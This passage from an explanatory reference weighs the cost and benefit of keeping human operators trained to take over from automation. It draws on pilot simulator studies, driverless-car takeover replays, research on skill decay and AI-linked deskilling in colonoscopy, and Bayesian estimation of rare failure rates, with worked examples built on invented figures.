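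A recovery gain is therefore hard to estimate from this experiment. Having a second pilot helped people notice, understand and save time, but didn't increase the share of aircraft that landed. These results are compatible because the experiment was too small to tell a safe arrangement from a dangerous one by counting crashes. One might see six landings out of six even if a lone pilot had a one-in-three chance of crashing.

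It also varied the number of pilots rather than how much they had practised, since every participant was current on the aircraft. A test of the recovery gain would instead take crews of the same size, give half of them the refresher, withhold it from the other half for a year, and then surprise them all with the same failure. If the true recovery rates were 0.55 and 0.05, about 15 crews in each group would give an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. If they were 0.6 and 0.5, it would take about 400 in each. An organisation can therefore detect a very large effect with a small trial, but it may be unable to run one large enough to detect a modest effect, which might still justify the refresher's cost.

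A later European study relied more on participants' accounts than on statistics. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich and gave them two hydraulic failures in succession while the captain was resting. The procedure barred the captain from helping for 15 minutes, to allow for grogginess after sleep, but six of the nine captains began helping sooner. Three of the lone pilots rated their mental workload near the top of the scale. Several participants said the task was manageable only because the A350's autopilot kept working, and one captain thought it would have been "really hard" in the older A330 or A340. The researchers made no claim about how likely such problems are in service.

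Those comments matter for a takeover reserve because they concern what still works after a failure. Pilots who lose one system but keep the autopilot have time to think. When the autopilot fails, flying by hand takes up attention they need for diagnosis, and several steps in the chain get worse together.

### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Driverless-car developers can measure the value of a takeover more directly. During testing, a trained driver sits at the wheel and takes control when something looks wrong. Engineers then use counterfactual simulation to estimate what would have happened without the takeover. They load the recorded scene into a simulator, let the driving software carry on, and see whether the car hits anything.

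*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a trained driver at the wheel. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts, and simulation predicted 29 more if the drivers had not taken over. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. By this estimate, the drivers prevented more contacts than the cars experienced, but each one they prevented would have caused only a small loss.

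The method can also measure the harm that people do, which a count of interventions cannot. Suppose test drivers take over 10,000 times, and simulation predicts that 100 of those situations would have ended in a collision. In three of the 100 the car crashes anyway, so the drivers recovered from 97 percent. In the other 9,900 the software would have coped, but two drivers swerve into something. Unneeded takeovers then cause a collision about once in 5,000. (All of these numbers are invented.)

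The result could overstate how much the driver helped. The simulation relies on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. If it assumes that the car behind would not have braked, it will predict collisions that an alert motorist would have avoided. Test drivers are also paid to watch the road continuously, so their success rate is weak evidence of how well someone would do if they had to be called to the controls.

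The comparison is also with no human, rather than with an unpractised driver. A developer could come closer to measuring the effect of practice by putting practised and unpractised people into the recorded scenes in a driving simulator. If the developer first sorted the scenes by what the software would have done, it could use the sessions for situations where a takeover matters.

### When the human makes things worse

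In February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407 was approaching Buffalo, New York, when its control column began to shake, warning of a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The autopilot disconnected as designed, leaving the captain in control. He should have lowered the nose, but he pulled back, which drove the aircraft into a stall. It crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave his inappropriate response to the warning as the probable cause.

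American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York in November 2001, killing 265 people. Shortly after take-off it hit wake turbulence from a larger jet, and the first officer, who was flying by hand, pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side. The resulting forces tore off the tail fin. The Safety Board judged his inputs unnecessary and excessive, and found that the sensitivity of the rudder controls and parts of American's training in recovering from upsets had contributed to the accident. It found that a simulator exercise in that training could have led him to overestimate how much wake turbulence affects a large aircraft and how forcefully he should respond.

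These accidents belong in different parts of the calculation. The Colgan captain had to take over because the autopilot had disconnected, so his mistake was a failed recovery, and such failures lower the recovery rate. No automation had failed on flight 587, so that crash resembles the harm from an unneeded takeover, in which a person intervenes forcefully when a smaller response, or none, would have been enough.

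Flight 587 is also a reason not to assume that the recovery gain is positive. In the invented chain, practised operators reach the last step 68 percent of the time. If training had taught them the wrong action, and they chose the right one less than 7 percent of the time at that step, they would recover less often than people with no practice, despite doing better at every earlier step. A simulator that behaves differently from the real system can teach this sort of error, and passing every exercise will not reveal it.

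Accidents are too rare to show how often practised people do harm, but small slips occur in simulators. In the A350 study, one pilot flying alone accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure. A second warning alerted him, and he switched it back on. He blamed his workload. Rutten and colleagues thought such a slip might go unnoticed for a short time in other circumstances.

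The invented organisation can now put a value on H, the yearly harm from unneeded takeovers. Suppose that keeping operators ready leads to 50 of these a year, and that each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing the $500 million loss. Then:

H = 50 × (1 / 50,000) × $500m = $0.5m a year

net yearly value = $4m − $2m − $0.5m = $1.5m

break-even rate = ($2m + $0.5m) / (0.4 × $500m) = 0.0125 a year

The reserve is still worth keeping at the central failure rate of 0.02. It would no longer be worth keeping if each unneeded takeover had a 1 in 12,500 chance of causing the loss, or if there were 200 unneeded takeovers a year at the original risk.

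The organisation could count the 50 takeovers from its logs, but it could not observe the 1 in 50,000 risk that a takeover ends in a loss, which would produce only one loss in a thousand years. It would have to estimate that risk by replaying takeovers or by checking how often they end in a near miss.

H does not necessarily fall as the automation becomes more reliable. A failure rate of 0.01 would cut the reserve's benefit to $2 million, while 50 needless interventions a year would still cost $0.5 million. These interventions could even become more dangerous, because an organisation loses more by overriding better automation. The cheapest remedy may be to teach people when to leave the system alone, for instance with exercises in which an alarm is false and the correct response is to do nothing.

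### Better automation changes which failures remain

Improvements in reliability rarely remove failures at random, because engineers fix the faults they understand. Those are often faults for which they could also have written a good procedure for people. Once the automation handles them, the remaining failures may be ones that people cannot handle either. Because of this selection effect, the average recovery gain can fall along with the failure rate, even if operators are as skilled as before. The reserve then loses value faster than the failure rate falls.

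Suppose better automation cuts the invented organisation's failure rate from 0.02 to 0.01, while the refresher round and unneeded takeovers still cost a total of $2.5 million. The expected value of keeping people trained then depends on how much practice helped with the failures that no longer happen.

| Average recovery gain in the failures removed | Average gain in those that remain | Expected benefit | Net yearly value |
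|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | $1m | −$1.5m |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | $2m | −$0.5m |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | $3m | $0.5m |

The first row matches the earlier case in which engineers eliminated stoppages. An organisation that kept using 0.4 would expect a benefit of $2 million and get $1 million. The last row shows the opposite case, in which engineers have automated the response to faults that happen too fast for people to react to, as Bainbridge recommended. The remaining problems are slower, so practice helps more, and the reserve still pays for itself despite the lower failure rate.

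Holbrook and colleagues gave a reason to expect harder failures. Operators have to handle whatever designers overlooked, and the number of states that nobody anticipated grows as systems become more complex. Unforeseen failures are hard for people because no checklist fits them, but they are also where people are arguably most useful, since the automation has no prepared response either. The direction of the selection effect therefore depends partly on what people have practised. Understanding how the system works might help with an unknown fault, but rehearsing known faults does little.

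The drive shaft failure in the NASA and FAA experiment is one example. With only one source of main electrical power left, the aircraft automatically cut power to some equipment (load shedding), which made the air-conditioning units trip off at unpredictable moments. To keep the cabin pressurised, pilots had to watch the units and reset them repeatedly. One warning light led to a checklist that did not mention resetting them and could not restore the pressure. Kramer and colleagues noted that pilots' training does not usually cover load shedding because it is too complex. Seven of the 18 crews lost cabin pressure, including some with two fully qualified pilots. The simulator may have made this harder, since several pilots said they would have felt the pressure change in their ears in a real aircraft.

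A refresher built around the existing checklists would not have helped those seven crews much. Better displays might have helped, and Kramer and colleagues suggested showing pilots the state of the electrical and air systems and automatically bringing up the relevant checklists. These displays would also help unpractised pilots, so they could raise everyone's chance of recovery while reducing the benefit of practice.

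An organisation that upgrades its automation therefore needs to re-estimate the recovery gain as well as the failure rate. It can test practised and unpractised staff, without warning, on the faults that the new system fails to handle in testing, and compare how often each group recovers. It also needs to check the avoidable loss, since the faults that are hardest to recover from may also be the most expensive.

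## How skill fades and how often to refresh it

In the invented organisation, the recovery gain is 0.5 just after a refresher round and then fades until the next one. The best interval between rounds depends on how fast the gain fades, how often the automation fails, and how much an unrecovered failure and a refresher round each cost.

### Skill loss without practice

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, stopped practising and took a test later. It measured the loss of skill in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. People tested within a day had lost almost nothing. Those tested after more than a year had lost about 1.3 standard deviations (the abstract gives 1.4), so the average person did worse than about nine in ten had done straight after training.

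Only three results covered gaps of more than a year. Over shorter gaps, the loss did not rise steadily with time. It was 1.5 standard deviations after one to two weeks but 0.65 after one to three months, probably because the studies used different tasks. People lost more on cognitive tasks (1.15) than on physical ones (0.75), and three times as much when the test measured accuracy as when it measured speed. People who have to take over may therefore lose the ability to understand a fault before they lose the ability to work the controls.

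*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer meta-analysis, draws on 1,344 results for skills that involve movement. Without practice, people lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months when the test measured accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for a mix of the two. If skill decays exponentially, losing a constant proportion of what remains, those half-lives correspond to decay rates of 1.28, 0.64 and 0.76 a year.

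The example of the invented organisation uses a slower rate of 0.5 a year, which halves the gain in about 17 months. Its operators have years of experience, whereas 88 percent of the results that Arthur and colleagues pooled came from laboratories, and losses may be smaller at work. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pools 111 results from research relevant to organisations, reports an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

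Even at the slower rate, the gain falls from 0.5 to 0.30 in a year. A drop this large can result from small losses at each step of the recovery chain, because they multiply. If practised operators became 10 percent less likely to succeed at each of the four steps, their chance of recovery would fall from 0.55 to 0.36 and the gain from 0.5 to 0.31.

### Which flying skills survive

Research on airline pilots also suggests that thinking skills fade first. Gan and Gan cite simulator evidence from Casner and others (2014) that pilots who rely on automation retain their manual control of the aircraft better than they retain the thinking skills that flying by hand requires. In a refresher that mainly rehearses handling, pilots would therefore be practising the skills they are least likely to have lost.

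Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. According to Gan and Gan, recent flying predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. This is a reason to hold regular refreshers rather than rely on veterans, but it is only a correlation. Pilots who often fly by hand may do so partly because they are good at it, so making others practise as much might help less than the correlation suggests.

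A refresher can restore only what people once knew. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which software developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI scored 17 percent lower on a later test of understanding, code reading and debugging. Staff who join after the automation arrives may need full initial training before a yearly refresher helps them much.

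### Colonoscopy after the introduction of AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken people's unaided work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Doctors judge its quality partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen.

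The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors had the AI only on certain days, so they still did nearly half of their examinations without it, an average of two or three a week each. People who do a task that often should not forget it in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and became less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

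The study also cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the comparison. The centres used the spare capacity to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time to look for them. Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, noted that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect detection (Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). She also found it unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to unaided examinations.

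With the AI on, detection in the later period was 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors had managed without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials had led researchers to expect the AI to raise detection by about eight percentage points. The difference from the earlier period was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it is a reason to suspect that the patients or working conditions had changed. The AI might also have made doctors less attentive whether it was on or off.

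A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres, because that measure needs no laboratory result. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before the AI and 27.2 percent after its removal. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate after adjustment for other factors.

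The two results are less contradictory than they look. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also measured performance at different times. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian trial averaged each doctor's results over many examinations, usually 80 or more, after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss might disappear once people work unaided again.

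Even a temporary loss of ability can be harmful when people have to take over from failed automation. Someone who regains their concentration after 20 unaided colonoscopies has recovered quickly by the standards of the Norwegian trial, but an operator who takes over may have only one attempt. Neither study provides a decay rate for people who have stopped practising altogether, so the calculation below uses one from general research on skill.

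### The best interval between refreshers

Frequent refresher rounds cost more, but infrequent ones leave people out of practice for longer, so the best interval balances the two. The derivation is this reference's own, not a published result.

Suppose each round costs c and restores the gain to g₀, which then decays at a rate of δ (delta) a year. After t years the gain is g₀e^(−δt). If rounds take place every T years:

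average gain = g₀ × (1 − e^(−δT)) / (δT)

net yearly value = λ × L × average gain − c / T

In the invented organisation, c is $2 million, g₀ is 0.5 and δ is 0.5 a year. The failure rate is 0.02 a year and the avoidable loss is $500 million. Leaving out harm from unneeded takeovers for now, the results are:

| Years between rounds | Average gain | Expected yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Net yearly value |
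|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | $4.42m | $4.00m | $0.42m |
| 1 | 0.39 | $3.93m | $2.00m | $1.93m |
| 1.65 | 0.34 | $3.41m | $1.21m | $2.19m |
| 3 | 0.26 | $2.59m | $0.67m | $1.92m |
| 5 | 0.18 | $1.84m | $0.40m | $1.44m |

A yearly round gives an average gain of 0.39, the source of the working figure of 0.4. The best interval is about 20 months, but the organisation loses little by choosing a shorter or longer one. A round every three years has almost the same net value as a yearly one, although the gain falls to 0.11 by the end of the three years. An organisation that also needs a minimum level of skill at all times would prefer yearly rounds.

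To find the best interval exactly, set the derivative of the net yearly value with respect to T to zero. With x = δT, this gives:

**1 − e^(−x)(1 + x) = cδ / (λLg₀)**

For the invented organisation the right-hand side is 0.2, so x is 0.82 and T is 1.65 years. When x is small, the left-hand side is close to x²/2, which gives a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator:

**T ≈ √(2c / (λ × L × g₀ × δ))**

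This gives 1.26 years, which is too short because the approximation assumes that skill falls in a straight line, whereas exponential decay slows down. Using this figure instead of the exact answer would still cost the organisation only about $70,000 more a year.

According to the approximate formula, halving the failure rate lengthens the best interval between practice sessions by a factor of √2, so people would practice about 30% less often. The formula works well when the interval is short compared with the time skill takes to fade. At lower failure rates, the exact interval grows faster than the formula predicts, rising from 1.65 years to 2.75 when the failure rate falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and to about six years at 0.005.

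Below 0.004 failures a year, no refresher pays for itself, however long the organisation waits between rounds. A single round produces an expected benefit of λLg₀ in its first instant, at a yearly rate, and that rate then fades at δ. Over all future years the benefit adds up to λLg₀/δ, which has to exceed c. The lowest failure rate at which a refresher can pay is therefore:

cδ / (L × g₀) = ($2m × 0.5) / ($500m × 0.5) = 0.004 a year

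The original break-even failure rate of 0.01 assumed a yearly refresher round. If an organisation can space its rounds further apart, the reserve can be worth keeping at lower failure rates. Harm from unneeded takeovers removes much of this advantage. If that harm stays at $0.5 million a year for as long as the reserve exists, the lowest failure rate at which the reserve is worth keeping rises from 0.004 to 0.009, with a round about every three years.

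The decay rate affects the value of the reserve much more than the schedule. If the gain faded at 1.28 a year, the rate implied by the meta-analysis for accuracy, the best interval would fall only from 1.65 years to 1.34. The net yearly value at the best interval would drop from $2.19 million to $0.90 million, and the lowest failure rate at which practice is worthwhile would rise to about 0.01. Faster fading calls for more frequent practice but also reduces the benefit of each round, and these effects partly offset each other in setting the best interval.

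All these figures are based on the assumption that every round costs the same and fully restores the gain. A short reminder after six months might cost less than a full day after two years, which would favour shorter intervals. The failure rate and the decay rate are also fixed in the formula, whereas in some economic models skill changes with how much work the automation does.

### Comparison with standby equipment

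Engineers face a similar problem with equipment that sits idle until an emergency, such as a backup generator. It can break without anyone noticing, so they test it regularly and repair any faults they find. If hidden faults arise at a rate of r a year and engineers test every T years, the generator is out of action about rT/2 of the time. Balancing the resulting losses against the cost of testing gives an interval of about √(2c / (λLr)), which is the approximate formula for refreshers with r in place of g₀δ.

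The same mathematics applies because a generator might have broken since its last test, just as a person might have forgotten the procedure since the last refresher. But engineers test each generator and repair only those that don't work, while a refresher round trains everybody, including those who still remember. If an organisation could cheaply identify who had lost the skill, it could retrain only those people, which would lower c and make shorter intervals worthwhile.

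Operators who attended the same refresher are also more likely to fail together than generators, which may break down independently, because the operators have all gone the same length of time without practice. Staggering the refresher so that a different quarter of the staff attends every three months keeps the cost and the average gain the same, and means that at any time some of the team have practised recently. This helps if one well-prepared person can guide the others.

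### Rules for reactor operators and airline pilots

US regulators set much shorter intervals than the invented organisation would choose. Gan and Gan describe the requirements for reactor operators and airline pilots. To keep an active licence, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning to the role. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

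Quarterly rounds would be the best choice for the invented organisation if its automation failed 0.56 times a year, nearly 28 times as often as it does. At the actual failure rate, a round would have to cost about $72,000, or $180 for each of the 400 operators, instead of $2 million.

The low-cost case is closer to what the rules require. Operators who work regular shifts and pilots who fly short routes meet the quarterly minimum by doing their jobs. The requirement mainly affects licence holders who spend most of their time on other work, and pilots who share the landings on a few long flights. Because most of the practice comes from ordinary work, a short interval can be sensible even when failures are rare.

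These minimums keep people familiar with normal operation, which may include very little of what a takeover requires. A reactor operator can work seven shifts without diagnosing a fault, and a pilot can make three landings without an instrument failure. For rare events, the reactor rules also require an annual operating test and annual practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. That yearly interval is much closer to the 1.65 years calculated for the invented organisation.

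In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to include more manual flying in their operations and training, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors concluded that the FAA had no procedure for making sure pilots kept those skills and was in a poor position to know how often they flew manually. The FAA therefore could not tell whether its advice had changed anything.

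### What simulator sessions leave out

People in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong, which makes it much easier to notice. The colonoscopy and mammogram studies suggest that people look less carefully when they expect a machine to help them. A day in the simulator may do little to change that habit, because nobody looks less carefully during an exercise about failures. In the invented recovery chain, operators would practise understanding the fault and carrying out the procedure, but their chance of noticing the fault could keep falling.

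A training session also tends to start from a known state, after a briefing that operators would not get before a real takeover. Starting the exercise in the middle of a shift, with no briefing and with misleading information already on the screens, can make it more realistic.

Skill may transfer poorly when the real setting differs from the training room. In the studies that Arthur and colleagues pooled, the loss was 0.94 standard deviations when people were retested in the conditions they had trained in, and 2.07 when conditions had changed. Only four results involved changed conditions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But earlier work that Arthur and colleagues cite suggests that a simulator's appearance may matter much less than whether success on it requires the same performance as the job.

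Designers also draw exercises from the failures they can imagine. Gan and Gan note that simulation with deliberate practice has outperformed traditional clinical training for specific medical skills, but that trainers have to check for each task whether exercises reproduce the range of cases in routine work. An organisation could widen the range by recreating near misses from its own logs and those of other users of the same system.

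### Measuring readiness with seeded faults

Seeded faults are planted errors like those in the pay scheme described earlier. They keep people attentive and, unlike attendance records, can also measure how ready the reserve is.

An organisation without a simulator could insert faults into a copy of the control screens that replays recorded data. To test how people would cope if the automation stopped, the organisation should remove the automation and insert a fault. To test whether people trust the automation too much, the organisation should leave it running and have it give a wrong answer. People who do well on one test may not do well on the other.

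Seeding could also reduce the uncertainty about colonoscopy. Researchers could show doctors recorded examinations with known adenomas before they start using AI, while they use it and after it is removed. If doctors saw the same recordings in an order that varied between them, a change in patients could not explain a fall in detection. This would test only part of the skill, because doctors would be watching a recording rather than steering a camera. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work both with and without AI in random order.

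The test should include normal cases as well as faulty ones, because otherwise people can score well by reporting a problem every time. In Gan and Gan's numerical example, reviewers who accept a false-alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5 percent raise their detection of errors from 21.5 to 50.6 percent without becoming more skilled. Among people kept ready to take over from automation, those extra false alarms could become unneeded takeovers, so the organisation has to count false alarms as well as detected errors.

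Only the first attempt after a gap cleanly measures what someone has retained, because people start to relearn as soon as they begin the exercise. *Procedural skill retention and decay* raises this as one of the problems with research on the subject. An organisation can give each operator several faults for practice, but should estimate the decay rate from their performance on the first one.

The invented organisation has enough staff to make such an estimate. It could give a seeded fault to 100 operators in the week after their refresher and to another 100 just before their next one, a year later. If its assumptions are right, about 55 of the first group and 35 of the second will recover, and the trial will have about an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At one hour per operator, the trial would cost about $50,000 in operators' and instructors' time.

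That money would help more in deciding whether to keep the reserve than in improving its timetable. If the organisation estimates its failure rate at 0.008 a year and ignores unneeded takeovers, occasional refreshers are worthwhile when the gain decays at 0.5 a year but not when it decays at 1.28 a year.

An organisation that uses test results to decide when to retrain people has to allow for the time retraining takes. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, people lose 10 percent of their skill in each period and new training needs four periods to take effect. To stay at the required level, the organisation has to begin with 37 percent more skill than it needs. If it waits to retrain people until tests show that their skill has fallen to the minimum, they will be below it until the training takes effect.

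## Estimating the failure rate when no failure has been seen

The calculation so far assumes a failure rate of 0.02 a year. Suppose the invented organisation's evidence is that ten comparable plants have each run the same automation for ten years without a failure, a total of 100 failure-free years. If the true rate were 0.02, the plants would have had two failures on average and a 14 percent chance of having none. The clean record is some evidence that the rate is lower, but it does not rule out 0.02. It is also consistent with rates so low that the reserve would be a waste of money.

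### Estimates from 100 clean years

Dividing zero failures by the years of operation gives a rate of zero, as if the automation could never fail. Bayesian statistics avoids this by starting from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before anyone looked at the record. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of t years without a failure is e^(−λt). Multiplying each rate's prior plausibility by this probability, then rescaling so the total is one, gives the posterior distribution. Before rescaling, a hundred years without a failure cut the weight on a rate of 0.05 per year by more than 99 percent, but the weight on 0.005 by only 39 percent.

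Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, set out the standard version, in which the prior is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After x failures in t years:

**posterior mean = (a + x) / (b + t)**

The prior therefore works like an extra record of a failures in b years. Two common priors are meant to add very little information. The uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, adds one failure and no years (a = 1, b = 0). The Jeffreys prior, which is designed to give equivalent results whether one works with the failure rate or the average time between failures, adds half a failure and no years (a = 0.5, b = 0).

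An analyst could also calculate an upper bound without any prior. If the rate were 0.03, the chance of 100 clean years would be only 5 percent, so 0.03 is the 95 percent upper bound. This shortcut of dividing three by the number of clean years is called the rule of three. With g × L at $200 million, the three estimates give:

| Estimate from 100 clean years | Failures a year | Expected yearly benefit | Net of the $2m cost |
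|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, Jeffreys prior | 0.005 | $1m | −$1m |
| Mean, uniform prior | 0.01 | $2m | $0 |
| 95% upper bound | 0.03 | $6m | $4m |

All three estimates rest on the same record, so the choice between them decides whether the organisation keeps the reserve. The two priors differ by half an imaginary failure, which is worth $1 million a year. The Jeffreys estimate would still justify an occasional refresher, because it is above the minimum of 0.004 calculated earlier for widely spaced rounds when unneeded takeovers do no harm.

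Using a prior that adds even less does not help. As a and b shrink towards zero, so does the estimated rate. Littlewood and Strigini showed that the method breaks down at zero because the result is no longer a probability distribution. The supposedly neutral priors also give absurd answers for new systems. After one year without a failure, the uniform prior implies a rate of one failure a year, which would make the reserve worth $200 million.

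Real prior knowledge is better, but the estimate then depends on how strong that knowledge is as well as on the average rate it implies. Suppose the organisation initially believed the rate was 0.02 a year. If that belief carried the same weight as having seen one failure in 50 years, the 100 years without a failure lower the estimate to 1/150, or 0.0067, and the reserve loses money. If it carried the weight of four failures in 200 years, the estimate falls only to 4/300, or 0.013, and the reserve is worth keeping.

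### Why expected value needs only the mean

A risk-neutral organisation, one that cares only about average results, can value the reserve using the average of the plausible failure rates, however widely they vary. The reserve's net value rises in a straight line with the failure rate λ, so its average over all plausible rates equals its value at the average rate. An organisation that is certain the rate is 0.01 should pay the same for a reserve as one that thinks 0.001 and 0.019 are equally likely.

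The median and mode of the same posterior distribution understate the expected loss, because much of that loss comes from the small chance that the failure rate is high. Under the uniform prior, the median rate is 0.007 and the mode is zero.

If the recovery gain is also uncertain and varies with the failure rate, the organisation needs the mean of the product λ × g × L. Suppose it thinks two cases are equally likely: a rate of 0.005 with a gain of 0.2, or a rate of 0.015 with a gain of 0.6. Multiplying the average rate by the average gain and by L gives a benefit of $2 million, but calculating the benefit in each case and then averaging gives $2.5 million.

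Using the upper bound in place of the mean adds hidden caution. Replacing 0.01 with 0.03 has the same effect as counting the $500 million loss as $1.5 billion. The amount of caution depends on the confidence level, which analysts usually choose by convention. A 90 percent bound would make the reserve worth $4.6 million a year, and a 99 percent bound would make it worth $9.2 million. Other staff may also add undisclosed margins, and overstating each of the three factors by half would more than triple the benefit. If an organisation has good reasons to give large losses extra weight or to dislike unknown probabilities, it should enter that adjustment as a separate item that others can see and dispute.

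### What a clean record can prove

Littlewood and Strigini showed that we can infer little about future failures from a clean record. With a uniform prior, a system that has run for t₀ years without a failure has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of running another t years without one. After 100 clean years, the chance of another 100 is 50 percent, and the chance of a failure in the next ten is 9 percent.

The problem is much worse for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. One failure would also be too few for a good estimate.

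Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli used published data on six programs to extrapolate how fast each one's failure rate would fall as programmers removed bugs. One program would have reached the target after programmers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Testing tends to reveal first the faults that cause frequent failures, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

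The invented organisation has an easier task, because its break-even rate of 0.01 a year is about one failure in a million hours. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is lower than this, it would need 300 years of operation without a failure. That is too long for a single plant, but 30 plants could accumulate it between them in ten years.

The more an unrecovered failure would cost, the longer the clean record needed to show that the reserve is unnecessary. If a failure cost $50 million, the break-even rate would be 0.1, well above the upper bound of 0.03, so the existing record would be enough to reject the reserve. If it cost $50 billion, the break-even rate would be 0.0001, and the organisation would need 30,000 clean years.

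Confidence in a very low failure rate has to come mostly from what people believed before testing. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants to conclude from a thousand-hour test with no failures that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. The assessor would have to believe before the test that the chance was 46 percent. Littlewood and Strigini reported that the British nuclear industry's guidelines never allowed assessors to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence seemed.

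### Conservative Bayesian inference

People can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, but they may be able to defend part of one, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below a certain figure. Conservative Bayesian inference gives the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with that partial belief would produce.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They asked how many miles a car must drive without a fatal accident to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A RAND Corporation study that used no prior implied 275 million miles. Assessors who were already 90 percent confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles, while those who were 10 percent confident would need 476 million.

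The same approach can find the highest average failure rate that fits the invented organisation's beliefs. Suppose that, before looking at the record, it had confidence θ that the rate was at most 0.002. By a theorem that Zhao and colleagues cite, the worst prior puts all of θ at 0.002 and the rest at a single higher rate, q. After t clean years, the mean is:

**[θ × 0.002 × e^(−0.002t) + (1 − θ) × q × e^(−qt)] / [θ × e^(−0.002t) + (1 − θ) × e^(−qt)]**

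The worst q is the one that makes this mean as large as possible. A very high q does little harm, because 100 clean years would almost rule it out. With t at 100, the results are:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.002 | Worst-case mean rate | Expected yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.013 | $2.6m |
| 17% | 0.010 | $2.0m |
| 50% | 0.0048 | $0.96m |
| 90% | 0.0024 | $0.48m |

If the organisation had more than about 17 percent confidence in the low rate, a yearly refresher would not pay for itself even under the worst prior. This threshold is more useful than the choice between the uniform and Jeffreys priors, because staff can argue about whether 17 percent is reasonable. They have to base that judgement on evidence other than the 100 years without a failure, such as design reviews or experience with earlier systems, or they would count those years twice.

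Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasised in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim an assessor wants to make. The prior that gives the least confidence that the rate is below 0.01, for instance, puts the doubtful part only just above 0.01. If the organisation with 17 percent confidence used that prior to calculate its mean failure rate, it would get 0.0075 instead of 0.010. It would then understate the reserve's benefit by a quarter while thinking it was being cautious.

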